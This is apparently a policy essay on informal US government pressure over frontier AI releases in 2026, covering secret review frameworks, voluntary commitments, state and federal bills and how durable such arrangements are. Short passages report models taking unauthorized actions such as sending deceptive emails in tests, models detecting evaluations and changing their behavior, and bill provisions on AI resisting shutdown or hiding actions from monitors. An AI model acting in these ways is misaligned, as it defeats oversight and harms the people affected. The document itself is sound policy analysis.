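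Congress also has leverage because it controls legal protections that the administration wants extended. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It relies on protections for companies that were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had said that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. In August the Senate voted to extend them only to 11 December. Lawmakers could demand the framework's text in return for a longer extension, but that would put GOLD EAGLE, a useful security program separate from the framework, at risk.

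An inspector general can examine an agency's records without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. The Justice Department's inspector general, for example, reconstructed what the FBI had done before it took Apple to court. The Commerce Department's inspector general could look into CAISI's testing and Lutnick's letters. The Executive Office of the President, which includes ONCD and OSTP, has no inspector general, so moving the government's model testers closer to the White House reduces this kind of scrutiny of their work.

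No inspector general is publicly known to have reviewed the 2026 requests. Inspectors general may hesitate to start a review because Trump removed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the removals were illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

### The press and the labs

Reporters have revealed more about the requests than courts and Congress have. The Wall Street Journal first reported the Mythos objection, The Information obtained Altman's memo, and Politico reported the request about British testers. But each story depended on someone who chose to talk, often for reasons of their own, and readers cannot check an anonymous account against a document. In August, reports differed on whether the White House had shown companies a final text or a draft.

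The labs know the most about these requests. Anthropic disclosed the June export letter, and OpenAI disclosed the request to limit GPT-5.6. Altman posted on the day of the preview that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", so by his account the request changed the launch substantially. But neither company is known to have published the framework or any of the officials' emails about partners.

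OpenAI's customers would have noticed that they could not use GPT-5.6, so the company had to give them some explanation. The general public lost nothing it had been promised when officials objected to new partners for Mythos or asked labs to keep models from British testers. In both of those cases, the companies at first declined to comment.

A lab has several reasons to keep government requests private. If it publishes one, it alone risks annoying the officials who will review its next model, while the public and its competitors share the benefit. It may not want to reveal its customer list or tell customers that the government rejected them. The framework is also supposed to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which may protect a lab's secrets but also limit what it can reveal. Keeping quiet also preserves a lab's advantage over companies that have not read the rules.

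### Who bears the costs without a voice?

Arthur Rothrock, chief executive of Legion LegalTech, gave a sworn statement supporting the FOIA suit. His company lost access to Fable in June. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes his description of approved organizations, reportedly about a hundred, that get models early under unpublished criteria. Rothrock does not know whether Legion's competitors are among them and has found no way to apply. He called each decision about which model to build on "a bet placed blind".

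Two investors gave similar statements. Tom Chavez, who founds and funds AI start-ups, said that secret rules favor established companies because young ones have no government-relations staff. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems for safety, said that investors can price a burdensome rule only if they can read it, and that secrecy therefore discourages the private testing officials say they want. All three men supported the plaintiff and have money at stake, but their complaint is specific, and officials could answer it by publishing the criteria.

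The framework excludes open-weight models, which spares their developers a 30-day wait. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that some of these developers did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

State lawmakers cannot read the framework either. Josh Becker, a California state senator who was considering a bill on AI standards that might overlap with it, said the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".

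Allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). By October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*. The five senators, quoted by MeriTalk, warned that customers and governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" American process could suddenly cut off access.

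People whom a dangerous model might harm have even less influence. They need to know whether the reviewers looked for the right problems, but the framework's secrecy hides mistaken approvals as well as unfair delays. In July the British institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so the tests do not show how the models behave in ordinary use. The institute published what happened, but the public does not know whether American testers had checked for such behavior before the restrictions on the two models ended.

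### The fear of favoritism

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that secret criteria would let a president reward friends. In one hypothetical example, the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside finds out. In another, the president delays a company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

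Free-market critics agree with the Center for American Progress that officials should not choose winners in private. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Neil Chilson's complaint about a sword hanging over every lab was also about officials' discretion. However, the Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily under a law with safeguards, while Thierer objects to the burden as well as the secrecy. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right signed a letter asking Trump to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

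There is no public evidence that officials have chosen or rejected a partner for political reasons. That is only mildly reassuring, because the names and criteria that would reveal favoritism are secret. Secrecy also prevents honest officials from proving that they treated everyone alike.

The government replies that publication would endanger national security, which is a serious argument for some of the material. A published threshold would tell foreign governments which abilities worry American agencies most, and might help a developer keep a model just below it. An organization publicly identified as having early access to a powerful hacking model could become a target for thieves. Protect Democracy accepts part of this argument and has not asked for the benchmarks or thresholds.

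The table gives a judgment on how far the security argument extends.

| Part of the framework | Does security justify secrecy? | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and threshold | Mostly | Who sets them and how often they change |
| Rules for storing and accessing models | Partly | A general description |
| Names of trusted partners | Partly, until the model's general release | The number, their industries and whether any are foreign |
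| Criteria for choosing partners | Rarely | The criteria and how to apply |
| Deadlines, responsible officials and appeals | No | All of it |
| Legal basis | No | The statute or other power officials rely on |

The government's own list supports the last row. The government withheld the draft order, its only record on legal authority, as privileged advice rather than as a national security secret. The NSA also published the terms of its voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981 without revealing what it knew about codes.

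### What would disclosure have revealed about GPT-5.6?

By the day of the limited launch, the public knew that officials had asked for the limits and had cited the model's hacking ability. The public did not know which customers officials had turned down or why, what the government's tests found, or what finally satisfied the testers. Proposals for more openness differ in how much of this information they would have made public.

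Officials could keep a public log of each request, with its date, the office that made it, the company and what they wanted. For GPT-5.6, a log would have confirmed the roles of ONCD and OSTP, established when the limit began and ended, and shown whether officials had made similar requests of Google or Meta. It would not have explained any of the decisions about customers. A log would have been more useful for the Mythos objection and the request about British testers, which the public learned of only from leaks. Officials might keep requests out of the log by calling them "conversations".

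*Requests in writing.* A written request would have settled whether officials claimed the right to approve customers, as Altman told his staff, or only wanted to see their names, as OpenAI's announcement suggested. But the 28 withheld messages show that officials already put a good deal in writing, and written requests can be checked only if someone outside is able to read them.

A writing requirement would matter most for conversations like the one between Lutnick and Altman. In May a federal judge ordered administration officials to preserve text messages about their work, including those on the encrypted app Signal, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). But the records of the president's closest staff generally stay closed to the public for at least five years after the president leaves office, which for this administration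 means until at least 2034.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that AI labs record every important decision and publish a summary. A lab could withhold details only for a stated reason and period, and even a classified record's existence would be public. Delayed disclosure would also suit officials. Suppose they had to publish their GPT-5.6 file 90 days after the model's general release on 9 July. On 7 October the public could have read the list of partners, the refusals and most of the test results, with details of any unrepaired software flaws removed. The partners' names would have been less sensitive by then because everyone could use the model. If one political party had received early access, voters would have learned of it almost four weeks before the midterm elections. A rejected customer would still have learned the reason too late to act on it.

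A right to reasons would give a rejected customer a short written explanation at the time of the decision. For GPT-5.6, officials would have had to tell OpenAI why they rejected each name, and OpenAI or the government would have had to tell the customer. Two similar companies with different results could then have compared their answers. Officials could leave out classified facts, but they might also give only a standard sentence about national security. The public would learn nothing unless a recipient shared the explanation.

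Companies could be required to report private government requests. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.6 request voluntarily, so a reporting duty would mainly have added the names of the offices and the number of partners and refusals. It would have made a larger difference in April, when Anthropic declined to comment on the Mythos objection. Such a duty would not depend on officials' willingness to disclose their own conduct. It would also give labs less reason to stay silent, because officials can hardly blame a lab for obeying a disclosure law.

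Investors may soon have a weak check on private requests. Two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to go public, and securities law requires them to disclose important risks. A government's power to delay a company's best product is such a risk, although the company might cover it in one general sentence of its prospectus.

Officials could get around a reporting duty by classifying the request itself. To prevent this, a law would need the rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, which lets officials keep a request's contents secret but not its existence. Britain's law on encryption notices gave Apple no such protection.

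## Can informal pressure do the work of regulation?

A rule on releasing frontier models has five jobs:

- set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to release;
- find out what each model can do before people misuse it;
- bind every company whose models could cause the harm;
- correct mistakes, both when officials hold back a safe model and when they let a dangerous one through;
- let companies plan, by telling them in advance how a review works and how long it takes.

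In 2026 informal pressure quickly got officials early access to some models. It was much less effective at the other jobs of regulation. Statutes could do most of those jobs better, but current American laws do not let officials stop a release, and Congress has not passed the bills that would.

### The case for asking

Speed is the best argument for informal pressure. Officials needed only OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6. Members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier models in July 2026, but neither had passed by early December, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in the meantime. Agencies are slow too, because they usually have to seek public comment on a new regulation.

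Officials can also fit a request to the problem. They can ask a lab to delay a release by two weeks, limit it to fewer customers or improve a filter, and drop the request once they are satisfied. They can act on secret information too. Suppose the NSA knows that foreign hackers are exploiting a flaw that a new model finds easily. Publishing a rule about it would warn the hackers, but officials could explain the danger to a few lab employees with security clearances.

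Legislators also struggle to define which models a law should cover. American bills often set a threshold for the computing used in training, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. As training methods improve, a lab may build a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable as those above it. Officials who deal with labs one at a time can instead look at what each model does.

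Ball and Frazier designed a voluntary process with these advantages in May 2026. A lab with a markedly more capable model would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would run objective tests that it had disclosed publicly. If the model threatened important computer systems, CAISI would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could use a federal fund to help governments and companies find weaknesses and protect their networks. The plan was meant to prepare defenders and gave CAISI no veto.

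Ball and Frazier thought labs would agree to a short federal review out of self-interest. They imagined a lab releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Losing candidates could blame the model for tampering, and a lab that had skipped federal testing would have trouble defending itself. If labs accepted a short review, politicians might also decide not to impose a compulsory one.

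This plan is better than the administration's voluntary framework. It has public tests, a short fixed period and a named tester, while the framework has a classified threshold, up to 30 days of government access and several offices sharing responsibility. Some of the framework's faults therefore come from its design, and other voluntary schemes could avoid them.

One step in the plan is doubtful. Before using the fund, CISA's director must consider whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a strong hacking model would probably count as a significant incident. But a model's general ability to hack is not a specific incident, so a cautious director might wait until attacks began.

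### Shifting standards and bargaining

A source familiar with the episode told Axios that a common scale for jailbreak severity might have made the June export controls on Fable 5 unnecessary. The Biden order that Trump rescinded had required labs to share their jailbreak test results. Those results would have given officials other cases to compare with Fable, though not a common scale.

Labs and their customers cannot plan around a standard that officials work out during a crisis. The law firm HSF Kramer told clients that letters to individual companies make the requirements volatile and prone to sudden reversals. It advised businesses that depend on American models to prepare to lose access without warning. It also suggested that cooperating with the government might work better than suing.

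That may be good advice for a client, but it replaces a standard with a negotiation. A lab can satisfy a published rule by fixing the flaw, but in a negotiation officials can ask for more. Anthropic, for example, promised them earlier access, staff and computing power before Fable returned. Two labs with equally risky models might also get different terms because one needs its release more urgently or has a worse relationship with the White House.

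### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The government had tried voluntary promises before. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangerous behavior, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

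In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

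The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Anthropic second with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, and each met only two of the three indicators. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

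A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the researchers counted only public evidence and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A lab may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some commitments were also a poor fit for certain signatories, since companies that mostly use other firms' models have fewer weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading labs, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

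Some high scores were generous, because companies that made no images or audio could get full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, so even OpenAI's score is weak evidence that the White House changed the company's behavior. The government had also set up no way to monitor the promises. At the time of the study, two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still had to search company websites to find out what the companies had done.

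On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a new accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

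Having an auditor is an improvement on 2023, but the reports go to each company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

Informal pressure also misses some companies that could cause the same harm, including Chinese labs and developers of open-weight models. A statute can cover any company that offers a model in the country, wherever it is based, although no law can recall every downloaded copy of a model.

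### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their credit for sharing information by signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) that gave government testers direct access to their models. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in 2026. CAISI assesses the models' capabilities and national security implications before the companies release them to the public. CSIS does not list Meta or Nvidia among the signatories, although both attended the August briefing on the framework.

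A bad test result cannot stop a release by itself, because CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no general power to block products. But the Commerce Department, which oversees both bodies, can restrict a model through export controls, and it cleared GPT-5.6 only after CAISI had done more testing. Labs therefore have good reason to treat CAISI's findings as more than advice.

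CAISI is also short of money. Its operating budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, Axios reported in July. A compulsory system would need the same testers, so a statute would not solve this problem unless Congress also paid for them.

Pressure can make the testers' work harder by giving labs a reason to hide what their models can do. Suppose a lab suspects that its new model can break into company networks. If it tests thoroughly and confirms this, officials may delay the launch by a month. If it runs only basic tests, it can truthfully say it found nothing alarming. It could also release the new abilities in several small updates, so no single version looks like a major advance.

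No lab is publicly known to have done this. OpenAI did the opposite in August when it publicly slowed work on GPT-6 Astra. Its own safety policy required the slowdown, however, so the case is less reassuring about labs with weaker policies.

Legislators can reduce, but not remove, labs' incentive to hide capabilities. Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared protect employees who report dangers, and California forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These measures help expose a lab that lies about its test results, but they do less about a lab that avoids testing, unless an outside auditor can require the tests.

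*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, which may also mislead testers. The paper calls labs' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six AI oversight arrangements it examines. But a model that recognizes a test could fool a licensed auditor as easily as a government tester invited by the lab.

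### What did the GPT-5.6 delay fix?

As far as is publicly known, neither the government nor OpenAI has identified a flaw that CAISI's extra testing of GPT-5.6 found, or a safeguard that OpenAI added because of that testing. It is also not known whether any early partners used the roughly twelve days of limited release to fix their own software.

The delay may still have been useful. Testing a model's safety before release has value even when testers find nothing wrong, and companies rarely announce that they have patched a serious weakness. But officials could have said whether they had found a problem without describing it. Because they did not, outsiders cannot judge whether twelve days was the right length, and the next lab can learn little from the delay.

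The Fable shutdown, which Commerce imposed by formal order, had a more visible result, Anthropic's new filter. But the security gain may have been small if, as Anthropic found, weaker public models could discover the same flaws.

Officials ended the GPT-5.6 limits faster than most courts could have, so if their request for the limits was a mistake, they corrected it quickly. But OpenAI had no formal way to make them reconsider, so the correction depended on the people who had made the request. If they had cleared a dangerous model by mistake, no published test results would have helped an outside expert notice.

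### What the statutes allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on their safety testing (MultiState, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes that would injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot order a lab to hold back a model.

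New York's legislature tried to go further. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no such ban and is similar to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires outside evaluations.

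AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Each lab writes its own safety framework and updates it as its models improve, which partly avoids the problem of outdated thresholds. The weakness is that the lab also largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws. It does not require approval before release, but Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The wording sounds like jawboning, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Act caps the fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge it in court.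 These powers took effect in August 2026.

A bipartisan group in the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo an annual independent audit, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (BillTrack50). The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents.

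The FRONTIER Act lets officials change its thresholds to keep them current. Trahan's summary describes a power to increase the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but officials will need to lower the computing threshold if labs learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step, but only after finding that a "covered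 incident" had occurred outside testing. These incidents include an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would stay in force during the secretary's review, and a company that ignored it could be fined up to $20 million a day. A lab that earned more than that from the system might be tempted to pay, so the secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the lab to court.

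| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Can officials stop a release? | On what standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | None; the developer publishes and follows its own safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | None; similar duties to California's |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model, with no advance approval | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
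| FRONTIER Act (US) | Not passed | Yes, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Not passed | Not before a first release; it could shut down a model in use | A covered incident has occurred |

Neither federal bill would clearly have authorized what officials got from OpenAI in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied because GPT-5.6 had caused no known incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to show an imminent catastrophe, and OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below the company's most dangerous category. The jailbreak would have made the case for restricting Fable somewhat stronger, but Commerce would still have had to connect it to catastrophic harm.

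Defenders of informal pressure can reasonably say that this leaves a gap, since a two-week check may be sensible well before a disaster is imminent, and officials can get one only by asking. But Congress could fill the gap by authorizing a short review with a deadline. That would keep the main benefit of Ball and Frazier's plan and also cover unwilling labs.

Some lawmakers were considering broader powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Center for American Progress, which favors a temporary power to restrict models, suggests that Congress might be able to override a president's use of that power.

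The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That bill and the AI Kill Switch Act will expire if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What the labs say they want

The leading labs have said they would prefer a more formal system. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. After the GPT-5.6 request, it asked for a repeatable process, though it did not say that Congress had to create one. Anthropic has been more explicit. In June, Amodei called for regulation that could block unsafe releases. The accord that both companies signed in September said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

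Labs have good reasons to want a statute. It would bind their competitors, and labs would know in advance what officials could demand. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, promotes it as giving developers "clear rules of the road".

But companies can support regulation in general and still resist particular duties. Drafts of both the California and New York laws required outside evaluation, but the final versions did not. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the New York provision and finds that the state bills that succeeded mostly resembled what companies already did. Anthropic's proposed transparency law would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS was surprised that the proposal did not require them to secure model weights, the area where companies had scored worst on their 2023 promises.

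## Is informal pressure more durable or more fragile than a statute?

Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another one, which the president can veto. Officials can end an informal arrangement by no longer pressing the labs. Informal pressure therefore looks more fragile, but some voluntary arrangements have lasted for decades, and presidents have declined to enforce statutes that Congress had not repealed.

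Four tests help with the comparison. Does the arrangement survive:

- a new president, or an adviser who changes the president's mind;
- a company that refuses;
- a court challenge;
- new companies or foreign rivals that never agreed to it?

Here, an arrangement survives if companies keep doing roughly what officials wanted without a formal order. A policy's wording can change while the companies' behavior stays the same, as happened with the executive order of 2 June 2026.

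### The signing Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office, where Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. Officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the text. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that at least two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had said they favored the order's voluntary reviews.

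David Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in late March, but he attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On Thursday morning he called President Trump. One official, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, said Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies build competing models, also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington.

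Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks had reportedly told the president that voluntary review would work as a licensing system and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. The draft already disclaimed any licensing requirement, so it is hard to see what rewording would have satisfied Sacks. Most of this comes from anonymous officials, and Trump might have balked even without the call.

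Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Tech Policy Press describes the two versions as nearly identical, apart from the shorter period of government access. The order still had support after the phone call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. More than 60 Trump supporters, including the former adviser Steve Bannon, had just written to the president asking for compulsory testing. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release.

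Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before Trump signed the order, concluded that American AI policy was "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last" and that stability would have to come from Congress. But the White House kept informally restricting Mythos even when Sacks had stopped the order, at least temporarily. Kahn describes this as ad hoc licensing of a single model, and notes that officials did not give the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tests had found almost as capable.

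Sacks had less success in June. After the GPT-5.6 request became public, he posted that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", Axios reported, but OpenAI's launch was still limited. A signing ceremony has a date and a draft text, so opponents know what to attack and when. They may not hear about a private request until the company has agreed to it.

### Why informal pressure might not last

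President Biden's main AI order lasted less than 15 months, from October 2023 until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing agencies to find and undo actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

Biden's order was more formal than anything the White House asked of labs in 2026, yet it took only one signature to end. A president could revoke the June order as easily. Private requests depend even more on who is in office. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were leading AI oversight together, with none fully in charge. If one of them left, the successor might make different demands, and labs would have no published text to hold the new official to.

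A request also can't force a lab to comply. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that labs can't really refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. That is true mainly because of the government's formal powers. When Anthropic kept Fable 5 online in June, officials had to issue an export order to take it down. A lab that expected to win quickly in court could refuse more easily.

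The biggest weakness of informal pressure may be competition from labs outside its reach. By late June, Chinese models held several of the top places on the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Axios attributed their recent growth to customers trying to save money, not to the government's restrictions, but customers who have already switched lose less when officials delay an American release.

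### Why it might

Informal pressure does not depend on a law or order that the next president could repeal. Officials objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos about a month before the June order existed, so a president could revoke the order and continue making requests. Courts also have little to review, since officials do not have to issue a decision that a company can challenge.

The fate of Biden's order supports both this argument and the opposite one. Labs' duty to report safety test results ended with the order, but the Commerce Department's small testing institute survived as CAISI. Three more companies signed voluntary testing agreements with it in 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary part of Biden's policy therefore outlasted the mandatory part and grew under Trump, who had campaigned against the policy.

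Labs and officials both form habits. Labs now have employees who work with government testers, and officials have experience choosing a model's first customers. The next president will also know that an "is informed" letter can take a leading model offline in an evening. Sacks worried about a later administration inheriting these practices, and warned that it could make the reviews mandatory. If he was right, informal pressure might last by turning into regulation.

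### Britain's press notices

Britain has had a voluntary system for keeping defense secrets out of the news since 1912. Ministers had twice considered a wartime censorship law and dropped the idea because they feared newspapers would oppose it. Officials and editors instead formed a joint committee, through which the press agreed to withhold certain military details. The system has outlasted two world wars and more than twenty prime ministers. Its existence was secret until a prime minister acknowledged it in Parliament in 1961.

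The modern version is the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee. It has five standing notices, which cover subjects such as military operations, nuclear weapons and the intelligence agencies. An editor who is unsure about a story can call the committee's secretary, a retired military officer, at any time, and is free to ignore the advice.

The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) give a recent example. Military personnel at sensitive bases had uploaded their running routes to the fitness app Strava, and a journalist planned to publish most of what the data revealed. The secretary advised leaving out anything that could show how to get into the sites. The journalist could still run the story, so following the advice meant giving up much less than a lab would by delaying a frontier model.

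Several features of the DSMA notice system help keep the press involved. According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, officials cannot issue a notice without consent from the committee's media members. The secretary serves both sides, although the Ministry of Defence pays the salary. Discussions with editors are confidential, but the committee publishes its standing notices and the minutes of its meetings. The notices do not apply to information that is already widely available. From the start, the press also insisted that officials treat all newspapers equally, but after the Second World War officials kept some notices from the Communist *Daily Worker*.

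The White House's voluntary framework has few of these features. Its text is secret, and labs are not known to have a veto over its terms.

Formal law also backs the British system. The DSMA Committee's *The DSMA Notice System* states that the secretary's advice "does not absolve editors from their responsibilities under the Official Secrets Act". In 1970 the *Sunday Telegraph* checked a story about the Nigerian civil war with the secretary, who raised no objection. Prosecutors charged the newspaper anyway, and a jury acquitted all the defendants the next year.

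Officials have also gone to court when they would not rely on cooperation. In 2023 a newspaper was investigating the leak of a list of more than 18,000 Afghans who had helped British forces, and the Ministry of Defence sought an injunction. The resulting order lasted about two years, and the press could not report even that it existed, according to New Law Journal's *List put Afghans at risk of Taliban reprisal* (2025).

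The system can fail when officials will not explain what worries them. A government department recently feared that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show secret decontamination techniques. The committee's staff could not advise the producers because the department considered its concerns too sensitive to share with them. Channel 4 broadcast the film, and the footage turned out to have been online for more than eight years. The White House had a similar problem in June when, by Anthropic's account, officials demanded that the company withdraw Fable but gave no details of the threat.

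The press notices have also become less important. The secretariat received 52 requests for advice in the six months to April 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 65. Journalists made only 19, according to the DSMA Committee (2026), and the most common subject was the notice system itself. Google, Meta and X have declined to take part, according to Techdirt's *UK Military Censors Dismayed US Tech Companies Won’t Do More Censoring*, a hostile article based on reporting by Politico. Foreign publishers were a problem long before the internet. In 1961 British newspapers followed a notice about the trial of the spy George Blake, while foreign newspapers on sale in Britain printed the details. Officials then sent a second notice asking the British press not to repeat those details.

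Voluntary committees can lapse. In 1952 Australia adopted a system similar to Britain's, but its committee last met in 1982, according to the National Archives of Australia's *D Notices* (2020). The British committee still meets twice a year and always has someone on duty to advise editors. That regular contact may matter more to its survival than the wording of its notices.

### Statutes can be fragile too

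In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance did not sell, companies such as Apple and Google would have to stop distributing the video app. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times, although the statute allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February, when Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in letters that they would not face penalties. The companies risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, which could have totaled $850 billion for the about 170 million American users TikTok claimed.

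A president's private assurances suspended a law that Congress had passed and all nine justices had upheld. ByteDance still gave up majority control of TikTok's American business in January 2026, about a year late, and it would have had little reason to do so without the law. If officials had only asked ByteDance to give up control, and had stopped asking in January 2025, the request would probably have achieved nothing.

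Old statutes are vulnerable in a different way, because judges may reject new uses of them. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a national eviction ban that health officials had based on a 1944 law about the spread of disease. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs, which the government had been collecting for about a year. A president who tried to license AI models under the Defense Production Act or the export laws could meet the same objection. A statute written for frontier models would be safer in court, though its enforcement would still depend on the president.

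### How the cases score

The table applies the four tests to six informal arrangements. "Untested" means the arrangement never clearly faced the test. The scores are judgments and cover only arrangements that became public.

| Arrangement | New president or adviser | Refusal | Court challenge | Newcomers and foreign rivals | Reasons |
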